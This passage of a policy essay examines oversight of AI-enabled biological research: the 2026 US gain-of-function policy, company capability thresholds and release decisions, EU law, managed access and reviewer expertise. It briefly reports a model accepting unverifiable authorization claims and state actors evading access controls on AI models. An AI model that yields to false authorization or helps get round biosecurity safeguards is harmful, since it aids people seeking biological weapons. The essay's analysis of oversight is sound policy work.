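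Institutions would have only 60 days to act on the guidance that is supposed to set out their IREs' standards, even if it appeared on time. Some also do not know whether they need an IRE. The CITI Program points out that one part of the policy requires an IRE at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential for DGOF, while another requires one wherever there is "any federal life sciences funding". Under the second version, a small college whose only federal grant was for studying bird migration would have to assemble a panel capable of reviewing dangerous pathogen research.

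### The arguments over the ban

Officials have defended the policy as tougher and clearer than what it replaced. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary of HHS, the federal health department, said the government was "replacing weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards." A U.S. Government web page introducing the policy describes the earlier rules as complex and subjective and the new ones as a single standard. It adds that the government doesn't intend to impede researchers from conducting or publishing basic and applied work. Bhattacharya argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders should all answer for how they do it.

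The claim about subjectivity is the weakest part of this defense. Two people can usually agree on whether a virus is on a list, but they may well disagree about whether an experiment could overwhelm hospitals. The government makes a better argument in the HHS press release, where it stresses that the policy is based on the consequences of research instead of a limited set of pathogens. A list can't name an organism nobody has made yet, and AI design tools will probably produce more new organisms.

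ASM supports strong oversight of pathogen research but expects the ban to hinder preparation for outbreaks. It objects that work that followed all the previous safety rules could now count as "dangerous". Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, was more ambivalent in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. He considered the policy a step toward holding other countries to American standards, but wanted the United States to invest in facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research.

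Better facilities would reduce the chance of an accident but do little about misuse, since someone who reads a published method for making a virus more transmissible doesn't need access to the laboratory where it was developed. Segal's alternative is therefore strongest for projects whose main danger is a leak. ASM also represents many of the scientists whose work the policy restricts, so it has expertise and an interest in the outcome.

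Hospital infection control specialists were also divided over the policy. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California medical center, argued that ending the funding would undermine prevention. Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, said the policy highlighted the importance of careful oversight. Brenna Doran, another consultant, asked "what specific gap" a new committee would fill. The survey of biosafety professionals that Snyder and colleagues cite offers a partial answer, since it suggests that the old committee missed many risky projects.

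In May 2025, Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of gain-of-function research because it could start a pandemic, cautiously supported the executive order behind the policy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Several other experts told *Science* at the time that the order's wording was vague and too broad. The policy was the government's chance to fix this, but it doesn't seem to have done so, since ASM made much the same complaint about the policy more than a year later.

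### Where computational work becomes reviewable

The policy applies to AI-enabled design if a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent that came out of in silico research, and the work would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research. It doesn't prohibit "purely computational" research, even when researchers develop models or design novel biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern.

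The boundary depends on what a proposal would make, not on who designed it. A university that wanted to build a virus designed by a company's model would need the same review as if it had designed the virus itself. The two definitions also require a biological agent. A synthesized piece of a virus can qualify if it could cause harm, but a file describing that piece doesn't appear to.

The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, so a team seeking federal life sciences money to train a biological AI model must still evaluate its proposal and sign an attestation. In nearly every case, the team will be able to truthfully attest that the project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research, because it involves no agent, and no one is then required to assess what the model could do.

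The exception for entities of concern depends on where research is done and who does it, rather than on its risk. Federal agencies can't fund any life sciences research in a country that the government lists as a concern, or by a listed institution or person elsewhere outside the United States. An American team that trained a model to make industrial enzymes resist heat could not use federal money for any part of the project done in a listed country. But a team that trained a model to predict how a dangerous virus escapes immunity could get federal money without an IRE or ITPRB review, as long as it did all the work in the United States.

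The exception makes sense as a precaution against sharing technology with rival states, but it has little to do with how hazardous a model is. The capability and data triggers that Hanke and colleagues propose would reverse the ranking of these two projects.

The new policy omits the 2024 policy's voluntary guidance on in silico research, so institutions are asked to do less in this area than before. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI overlap.

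The policy doesn't specify the group's members, when it will first meet or what it should publish. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body that will review how researchers use and develop AI in biology. This description goes further than the policy, which gives the group no power to examine a project or restrict a model. The group's findings could still matter, because the White House must review the whole policy at least every four years and take new technologies into account. Four years is a long time in this field, so a useful group would need to recommend changes sooner.

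Nextgov also notes that the administration wants AI to speed up biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, a program launched in November 2025. Reviewing every biological AI model would have worked against that aim. Without such reviews, safety depends more on screening DNA orders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were among those who signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

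### A virus designed first and built later

Suppose a university group wants to redesign the surface protein of a weakened respiratory virus, hoping to make a vaccine that protects against more strains. It first applies to NIH for money to do the design work with a biological AI model. The lead scientist attests that the project isn't DGOF or potential DGOF research, the university confirms this, and NIH checks the attestation and the names of the people involved. No one has to examine the training data, the model's likely abilities or the group's plans for releasing it. If no entity of concern takes part, NIH can fund the project without analysis by the IRE or the ITPRB.

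The model produces 200 designs, and the group wants to publish them. The policy directs institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but it doesn't require anyone to check these designs first. A cautious university could ask its IRE to check them anyway. It could also have reviewed the model before training, much as Hanke and colleagues suggest.

The group then applies for money to build five of the viruses, so there are now specific experiments to assess under the policy's definitions. The lead scientist has to consider whether a new surface protein might help the virus evade existing immunity or enter new tissues, and whether a weakened virus with such a change could do serious harm to society. If both seem plausible, the IRE joins the initial analysis before the proposal goes to NIH.

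If NIH wants to fund the work, the IRE and the scientist write the full assessment and the mitigation plan. They might propose first testing each protein on particles that can't reproduce and dropping any design that existing antibodies fail to recognize. The ITPRB would review this plan and advise NIH, which would make the decision. The university's biosafety committee would separately decide what containment the laboratory needs.

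If the group had instead set out to build a fully infectious virus that escapes current vaccines, perhaps to learn which future variants to prepare for, the project would have sought one of the seven outcomes. If the virus could cause an epidemic, the work would count as DGOF research and NIH could not fund it. Yet the computer work leading up to it could have been almost identical, and would have needed no more review than the vaccine project did.

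The group could also have put the design and construction in a single application. The IRE would then have been involved from the start, but it would have had to assess viruses that the model hadn't designed yet. With two applications, the reviewers see the actual designs, although by then the group may have published the model. Neither arrangement is clearly better, and the policy leaves the choice to the applicants.

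A year into the laboratory work, the group retrains the model on its results and gets a new batch of designs. The IRE's annual check might be months away. The lead scientist has to notify NIH if the aims of the research change, and stop if the risk has increased, but a new design with the same purpose may not seem to meet either condition. NIH could avoid the problem by stating in the terms of the award which kinds of design the group may build without asking again.

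## Review inside AI companies and outside checks on it

General-purpose language models fall almost entirely outside the July policy, because training one involves no biological agent and the companies that build the leading models don't depend on federal research grants. These companies review biological risk themselves, under frameworks that they write, publish and revise. While a biosafety committee judges whether a particular experiment is safe in a particular laboratory, a company's reviewers assess how much a model would help somebody who wanted to make a biological weapon, compared with what that person could do without it. Developers call this extra help "uplift".

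### Who evaluates, advises and decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all choose capability thresholds in advance, test new models against them and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

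OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new routes to severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

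| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the evaluations | Mostly its own staff, with some outside testers | Its own staff, with help from outside experts | Its own staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Who advises | Internal experts, who draft a risk report, and colleagues who criticize it | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | No named body |
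| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An "appropriate governance function" |
| What follows at a biological threshold | CB-1: software that blocks dangerous exchanges, controls on access, security against theft. CB-2: the same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | At the critical level: a written safety case, and safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable before release |

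Anthropic's framework comes closest to giving an outsider a vote. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The company needs their approval of the risk report only when its case depends heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar dangers. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its protections, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leaders. Google doesn't identify the people who approve its releases. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section on governance "thin" and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment.

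University biosafety committees are also internal panels, but they must include people from the surrounding community. The companies have no equivalent. Anthropic commissions outside reviews of some risk reports, and the reviewers can publish their criticisms. But it is required to commission a review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. A model could therefore reach CB-2 without a required outside review.

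Under all three frameworks, a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but its release is not automatically canceled. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company decided to treat the model's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry and released it with the corresponding protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though it had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, promises that the company "would not be launching" a model that reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and says that no model had reached that level as of July 2026.

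Google's reviewers may also consider what rival models can do. If another company's model is equally capable and less well protected, Google's release probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, each can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The two have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure what the model could do without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, shows how the company applied its thresholds.

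The company did most of the testing internally. People ran some of the biological evaluations and software ran others, with separate automated tests for each threshold. One of the CB-2 tests involved modeling and designing RNA sequences. Another asked the model to predict whether altered shells of adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that gene therapists use as a carrier, would package genetic material. Both tasks presumably stand in for the skills of a specialist who could design a weapon, though neither task produces one.

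Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model led on most of the life sciences benchmarks that Anthropic and its partners used, including those for protein design and bioinformatics. In June, Anthropic had decided that the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, also remained below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

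Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's biological safeguards, which it had changed over the summer. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic made both decisions itself, and each affected far more people than any university committee's decision could.

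Mythos 5.1 also accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, which is a concern for anyone who relies on Mythos to refuse dangerous requests. The finding comes from a general audit of the model's behavior, not a biological test, and separate screening software protects the public version. Still, it is a good reason for Anthropic to check who Mythos users are before giving them access.

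An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the CB-2 judgment depended on evaluations that need a lot of human labor. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than the RNA design task Anthropic introduced in May. Tests with people may well be better evidence because they come closer to what an attacker would do. However, they are slow, and to repeat them, outsiders would need skilled participants and access to a model without its safeguards.

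Anthropic also controls the threshold. It revised its definition of CB-2 on May 26, 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". The change may have been an improvement, and the company publishes each version of its policy. But its board can approve such a change after consulting the Trust, while NIH had to invite public comments before rewriting its biosafety rules.

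Anthropic kept the same arrangement for its next release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) invites biomedical research organizations to apply for access to Mythos through a recently expanded Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Government testers and European law

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute test models from the leading companies. An earlier system card from Anthropic lists adversarial testing with CAISI among its biological evaluations. It also lists the British institute's work as part of an assessment of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Government testers can bring knowledge of weapons programs that a company's staff may not have.

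Neither body licenses models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that US companies consult federal officials about these risks voluntarily, and that a growing number of people want the government to review new models and set safety standards instead. CAISI could take on that role. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. For now, a government tester who finds a problem has to persuade the company to act, though Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions.

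The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it can meet this duty. Providers that don't sign can comply in other ways, but the European Commission uses the Code as a guide when it judges their approach. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of these models.

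| Outside check | Must the company take part? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| Testing by CAISI | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU | The Act requires no approval before release, but the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing |
| EU Code of Practice | No, though signing is one way to show compliance with the Act | No |

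The Act therefore lets Europe remove a model from its market, but does not require a panel to approve the model before release. Removal would do little once people have downloaded the model's weights.

The companies have adapted their internal reviews to the new laws. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May that explains how its practices match the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and Anthropic has a similar document. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. These laws can hold a company accountable for its procedures, but they leave much of the judgment about what those procedures should find to the company.

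### What regulators have trouble seeing

In October 2026 GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identified three weaknesses in how companies report to the AI Office. First, regulators can't easily compare companies' results, because the companies use different methods, baselines and formats. For example, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, while Google said in July that its models were still below its critical level. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with a basic technical education and Google's concerns people with limited resources, so a regulator can't tell from these statements which model is more dangerous.

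The published tests are also hard to compare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on three models from spring 2025, one from each company, against a common reporting standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, but the companies still differed in what they disclosed. GovAI wants companies to report uplift in a standardized format. This would let the AI Office see whether two companies were accepting different amounts of uplift, though it wouldn't settle how much is acceptable.

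GovAI's second criticism is that companies have mostly evaluated the version of a model they release to the public, rather than the less restricted version they give selected users through trusted-access programs. Google's framework allows the company to skip its usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. Axios reports that Google counts the access it gives to trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as low-risk.

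A small group of vetted scientists is probably safer than the general public. But each of them can do more with the model, and so can anyone who steals an account or lies on an application. GovAI recommends evaluating these programs separately. Its earlier report from June, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, proposed that companies add other oversight whenever they relax a model's own restrictions. A company might, for example, keep fuller records of what trusted users ask and have a person check them.

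Third, regulators can see little of what companies do when they discover a problem, especially after a release. A disclosure by Anthropic in September shows why this matters. The company said that between December and August it had disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers sought help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern run significant dual-use research programs and "routinely evade our access controls", but it didn't take the cases as evidence that a biological attack was imminent.

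The public learned about these cases because Anthropic chose to publish them, sometimes perhaps months after they happened. GovAI wants companies to set up procedures for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting, publish tests of how well their safeguards resist biological misuse, and name a response for each capability threshold. The last of these is needed because Google's framework, for example, lets the company choose the specific safeguards after a model has reached the threshold.

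GovAI makes nine recommendations. Companies could adopt many of them now, but some depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

### Who counts as a legitimate user

Trusted access works only if someone can tell which users to trust. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, proposed a system for this in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The system covers specialized biological AI tools, many of which come from academic laboratories. Carter and Butchello consulted developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and based part of the design on six cases in which developers or funders had already introduced or considered access controls.

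They sort tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a level 1 tool, which has very little potential for misuse. Users of tools at levels 2 to 4 would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter requirements at each level. These checks would come after the decision to build a model, so they complement the review before training that Hanke and colleagues propose.

The requirements would also depend on how users get access. A developer loses control of a model once users download it, but can monitor people who use it through an API, which keeps the model on the developer's servers. Carter and Butchello would therefore let developers apply the less strict criteria of a lower risk level to API users. Some experts they interviewed thought that API access with basic identity checks could also make it harder for language models and other bots to use the tools.

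Some developers already do something similar for commercial and security reasons. Anyone can use through an API a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download its weights. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to have an institutional email address and agree to its terms.

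Under the proposal, the tool's developer or host platform would usually decide whether a user was legitimate. Carter and Butchello want the criteria to be transparent, defensible and consistent, but flexible enough for scientists in unusual circumstances. A researcher at a small institute in a poor country might have a good reason to use a vaccine design tool but lack the credentials that a Boston university provides automatically. Developers could still reach different decisions about the same person. The "Know Your Scientist" proposal partly addresses this problem by having the applicant's institution vouch for them.

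The proposal would not force developers to take part. Carter and Butchello instead suggest that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. This could appeal to academic groups, who often can't afford to run a model for thousands of outside users. Managed access is also most needed among these groups, according to Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons. Guerra explains in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that companies already restrict many of their biological tools and data because they are proprietary, so openly available ones are the greater concern.

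### Company judgment or binding triggers

Anthropic defends internal judgment mainly by arguing that AI is changing too quickly for fixed rules. It says nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Google likewise says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. The difficult judgment on Mythos 5 supports both companies' position. A rigid rule based on one test score could have blocked a useful model or, worse, approved a dangerous one that scored poorly.

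Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of risk. The version it adopted in February 2026 separated what the company promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

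This is a real difficulty, but it supports rules that bind everyone more than it supports leaving each company to judge itself. Anthropic, which for now judges its own safety arguments, largely agrees. It writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, including by deciding whose safety arguments are adequate.

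In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) thinks governments should agree now on what would make them act. Panjabi recalls hearing in 2023 that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi's team had already decided that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and told the national security adviser that there was no need to alert the president.

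Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI, each paired with an action:

- If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory, biological design tools should carry watermarks and other means of tracing their output.
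- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines should face wider screening.

The article appeared three days after President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. The accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, but it is voluntary. Panjabi objects that it largely lets companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

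The companies' frameworks also pair thresholds with responses, so the disagreement is more about who controls the triggers than about the triggers themselves. A company can decide that its model falls just short of a threshold, or redefine the threshold, without anyone else's consent. Panjabi's triggers also depend more on real-world events than the companies' thresholds do. Anthropic already believes that Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but Panjabi's first trigger requires evidence that such a person has used AI to get past a real experimental obstacle.

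By the time that evidence appeared, a model capable of providing the help would already be in use. Several of the actions are also needed to detect the triggers. If a sequence has no watermark or record of its origin, for example, a DNA supplier may be unable to tell that AI generated it. Independent testing and tracing would therefore have to begin before any trigger was met. A phrase such as "substantially reduced" would also need a measurable definition, and an official would need the authority to declare that AI had met it.

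The US government has made more progress on screening than on any other part of the plan. The White House issued its rules on buying synthetic DNA a month after Panjabi's article. But the rules don't bind privately funded buyers, and a bipartisan Senate bill on screening did not advance between January and October.

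## Who is qualified to review, and how reviewers are trained

In biology, judging whether an AI model has met a trigger takes knowledge of both living organisms and machine learning. The American rules on review panel membership describe the biological expertise in some detail but don't mention machine learning.

### Membership rules

| | IBC (NIH's draft policy) | IRE (July 2026 policy) | ITPRB (July 2026 policy) |
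|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Five | Five | Not stated |
| Required expertise | Ability to assess research with biohazards, plus specialists for certain kinds of work | Life sciences, with enough knowledge to review potential DGOF research | 13 named fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosecurity, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement |
| Members from outside | At least two from the community | Community members encouraged | Subject experts alongside officials |
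| How an AI specialist could take part | As an extra member or temporary consultant | As an extra member | Under "other relevant areas", if the panel chooses |
| Training required for members | Laboratory safety | None specified | None specified |

An institutional biosafety committee's membership depends partly on what its institution studies. Under NIH's draft, an institution with a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory would have to give a biological safety officer a vote. A committee reviewing gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, would need an expert in ecological risk, who could be a temporary consultant. NIH could write a similar rule for organisms designed with AI. At present, a committee may invite a machine learning specialist but is not required to.

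The July policy is stricter about biology and requires an institutional review entity (IRE) to have at least five members with life sciences expertise. A computer scientist with no background in biology would therefore have to be an additional member. A computational biologist might count toward the five, because the policy's definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. The CITI Program notes that the policy doesn't specify which existing office should take on the new duties. Many universities will probably turn to people who already serve on their biosafety committees.

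The independent third-party review body (ITPRB) has the broadest list of fields, though it leaves out machine learning. The body's cybersecurity experts should be able to judge whether a laboratory's data are safe from theft, but judging whether a model's predictions are good takes a different skill. The omission makes some sense because the policy doesn't cover most purely computational work. However, the ITPRB will also see proposals to build things that a model designed. The U.S. Government policy relies on what relevant experts would expect an experiment to produce. For a virus that exists only as a computer file, the relevant expertise surely includes knowing how often such designs work. Without it, the panel would have to trust the applicant or assume the most dangerous outcome.

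Such specialists are scarce, which favors a single central panel, but outsiders may at least be able to see which local panels lack them. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), institutions would have to keep a current list of their IBC members online.

### What virologists knew about AI in 2024

Virologists are obvious candidates for panels that review dangerous viruses. For *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) interviewed 21 people between May and July 2024, shortly after the government published the 2024 policy. They had contacted 84 people, 75 found through papers on virology policy and nine through referrals and university websites. Of these, 54 never replied, three stopped replying, and six declined because they lacked time or felt they didn't know enough about AI. Walsh and Gronvall excluded one interviewee from the analysis, an epidemiologist with little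 hands-on experience of virology. Of the remaining 20, 19 were academic virologists.

The interviews lasted about 45 minutes and covered AI's risks and benefits and how to govern and evaluate it. Walsh and Gronvall asked, for example, whether any experiments should be off-limits even on a computer, and almost everyone opposed a fixed list of banned experiments. They planned to discuss red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, and other published evaluation methods, but most interviewees were unfamiliar with them. After the first few interviews, Walsh and Gronvall narrowed the topic to what evidence would show that an AI model could design a novel pathogen.

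Most interviewees wanted laboratory results. Nobody suggested that computer results alone would be enough, although not everyone was asked. Many also objected to the term "novel pathogen", which might mean a slightly different variant of the COVID-19 virus or an organism with a function that nobody has seen before. The 2024 policy used much the same term.

Most of the virologists did not routinely use AI in their research, and some said they ought to use it more. The typical panel member in 2024 may have known even less about AI, since these interviewees had mostly written about policy and had agreed to talk about AI. But the sample was small and almost entirely American and academic, and many interviewees expected their views to change as they learned more, so the study is a poor guide to what virologists know at the end of 2026.

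The demand for laboratory evidence is harder to dismiss as a product of its time. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes a gap between how models perform on benchmarks and what people can do with them in a laboratory, and calls for rigorous laboratory validation.

However, a panel that insisted on such proof could hardly ever object to a model before its developers trained it, and the interviewees saw little or no benefit in making a suspected pathogen just to test a tool. A virologist who joined the kind of review Hanke and colleagues propose would have to accept weaker evidence than virologists normally expect of each other.

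### What AI agents can do now

The interviewees were especially doubtful that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether agents built on such models can plan a protein design project and operate the specialized biological tools it requires. The agent has to redesign a protein from a virus that infects humans, enhancing a harmful property while keeping the protein stable. Cai and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, didn't name the virus or the property, or publish the full scoring method.

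The ABLE benchmark has nine tasks. One is to plan the whole project, and the other eight cover its steps, from finding the protein's structure to choosing the most promising designs. Each of 15 models attempted every task ten times, and each attempt received a score between 0 and 1. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused to attempt any of the tasks.

Cai and colleagues also recruited 11 experts, each with a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience in a relevant field. The experts did three of the tasks without AI help. They had one hour to write a plan, four hours to generate new versions of the protein with a design tool, and two hours to choose the best of eight designs.

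| Average score | Writing the plan | Generating designs | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| All 11 experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Seven experts who met the preferred qualifications, including experience with such tools | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Four experts who met only the minimum | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

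The two leading models wrote more complete plans than the experts and were better at choosing among finished designs. The planning result may overstate the models' advantage, because the experts had only an hour and because a language model graded the plans against a checklist, which could favor long, exhaustive answers.

The models were much less reliable over the whole project. Cai and colleagues estimate a model's chance of completing it by multiplying its rates of perfect scores on the eight steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives

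$$1.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.6 = 0.027,$$

or just under 3%. The two rates of 0.3 come from identifying the parts of the protein that must stay the same and from working out a design strategy. Claude Sonnet 4 never got a perfect score on the first of these tasks, so its estimate is zero. Even Gemini's 3% is generous in one respect, because the agents received correct answers from earlier steps where they needed them, and the tools were already installed.

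These figures will date quickly. All 15 models are older than Claude Mythos 5.1, and current models would probably do better. ABLE also would not satisfy the virologists whom Walsh and Gronvall interviewed, since nobody made the proteins to see whether they worked. Nor did it measure how much the models would help a novice. But it does show that the computer work needs less human expertise than it used to, so reviewers can't assume that only a specialist team could use a biological AI model.

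Experts who had used such tools before scored higher at generating designs than those with only a general background in the field. The difference could be due to chance, because the lower-scoring group had four people and their scores varied widely. It still suggests that a panel looking for an AI specialist should ask which tools a candidate has used.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

A reviewer of a biological AI model has to understand the model's purpose and its training data. The stated purpose may not help much in judging risk. Walsh and Gronvall point out that tools someone could misuse to engineer a pathogen come far more often from other work, such as improving industrial enzymes, than from pathogen research. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the structures of certain viral proteins as sensitive even if another model predicted them, so a dataset could need review even if it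 contains no laboratory measurements. They caution that their examples of sensitive data are preliminary, so reviewers can't simply memorize the list.

Reviewers also have to judge a model's risk in context rather than look it up in a table. Chan and colleagues sort biological AI capabilities into risk tiers based on the capability itself, how accessible it is, and how much harm it could cause, and the tier can change with the context. They put AI agents that run laboratory experiments in the high tier because the risk grows with the agents' autonomy, regardless of any single result. A biologist used to asking which organism a project involves might not think to ask how often a person checks the agent's work.

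Reviewers also need to read test results carefully. On ABLE's task of generating designs, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29, far below the experts. But it often gave up early, and when Cai and colleagues excluded those attempts, its average rose to 0.97. A panel that saw only the lower figure could conclude that the model was bad at the task, when its main problem was failing to finish. The seven models that refused every task may be among the most capable. Their refusals are evidence about their safeguards, which somebody might remove or get around.

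Judging whether a computed design would work is difficult even for specialists. ABLE's final task, which provides software predictions for eight proteins and asks for the best three, is close to what a reviewer would have to do. The experts got a perfect score only about 30% of the time. This result supports Hanke and colleagues' recommendation that at least two reviewers assess each case independently, and is a reason to be wary when a panel's only AI expert sounds certain.

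Reviewers must also recognize information that could help someone cause harm. The July policy lists "informational" and "epistemic" risks among those scientists should consider, but defines neither. In their own paper, Cai and colleagues published the structure of the test and the models' scores, which other safety researchers need, but left out the details that might help someone repeat the design work. Ordinary peer review may be poor preparation for such decisions, because a peer reviewer normally asks for more detail about methods.

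Finally, reviewers have to recognize when a project exceeds their expertise. Under NIH's draft, a committee member reviewing lower-risk work alone would have to notice if an AI-designed change gave a familiar virus unfamiliar properties, and refer the project to the full committee or, through it, to NIH. A committee worried about an AI model has no comparable body to consult, because NIH's procedure deals with laboratory containment and the ITPRB reviews research with biological agents.

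### The training that the rules require

The July policy requires institutions to train researchers every year on dangerous gain-of-function research and to keep a record of who has accepted the policy. The scientist leading a project must also ensure that laboratory staff are properly trained. But the policy requires no training specifically for serving on an IRE or the ITPRB. IRE members who do research at the institution will presumably take the annual course, which should help them recognize a project that needs review, though assessing the project takes other skills. The agencies' guidance could still add training for IRE members, since it is supposed to set review standards.

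NIH's draft requires institutions to ensure that the IBC's chair and members have appropriate training in laboratory safety. A course on containment and protective equipment would apparently be enough, even at a university whose scientists regularly use AI to design viruses. Institutions would also have to post summaries of their training online where possible, which should make it easier to find out whether any of it covers AI.

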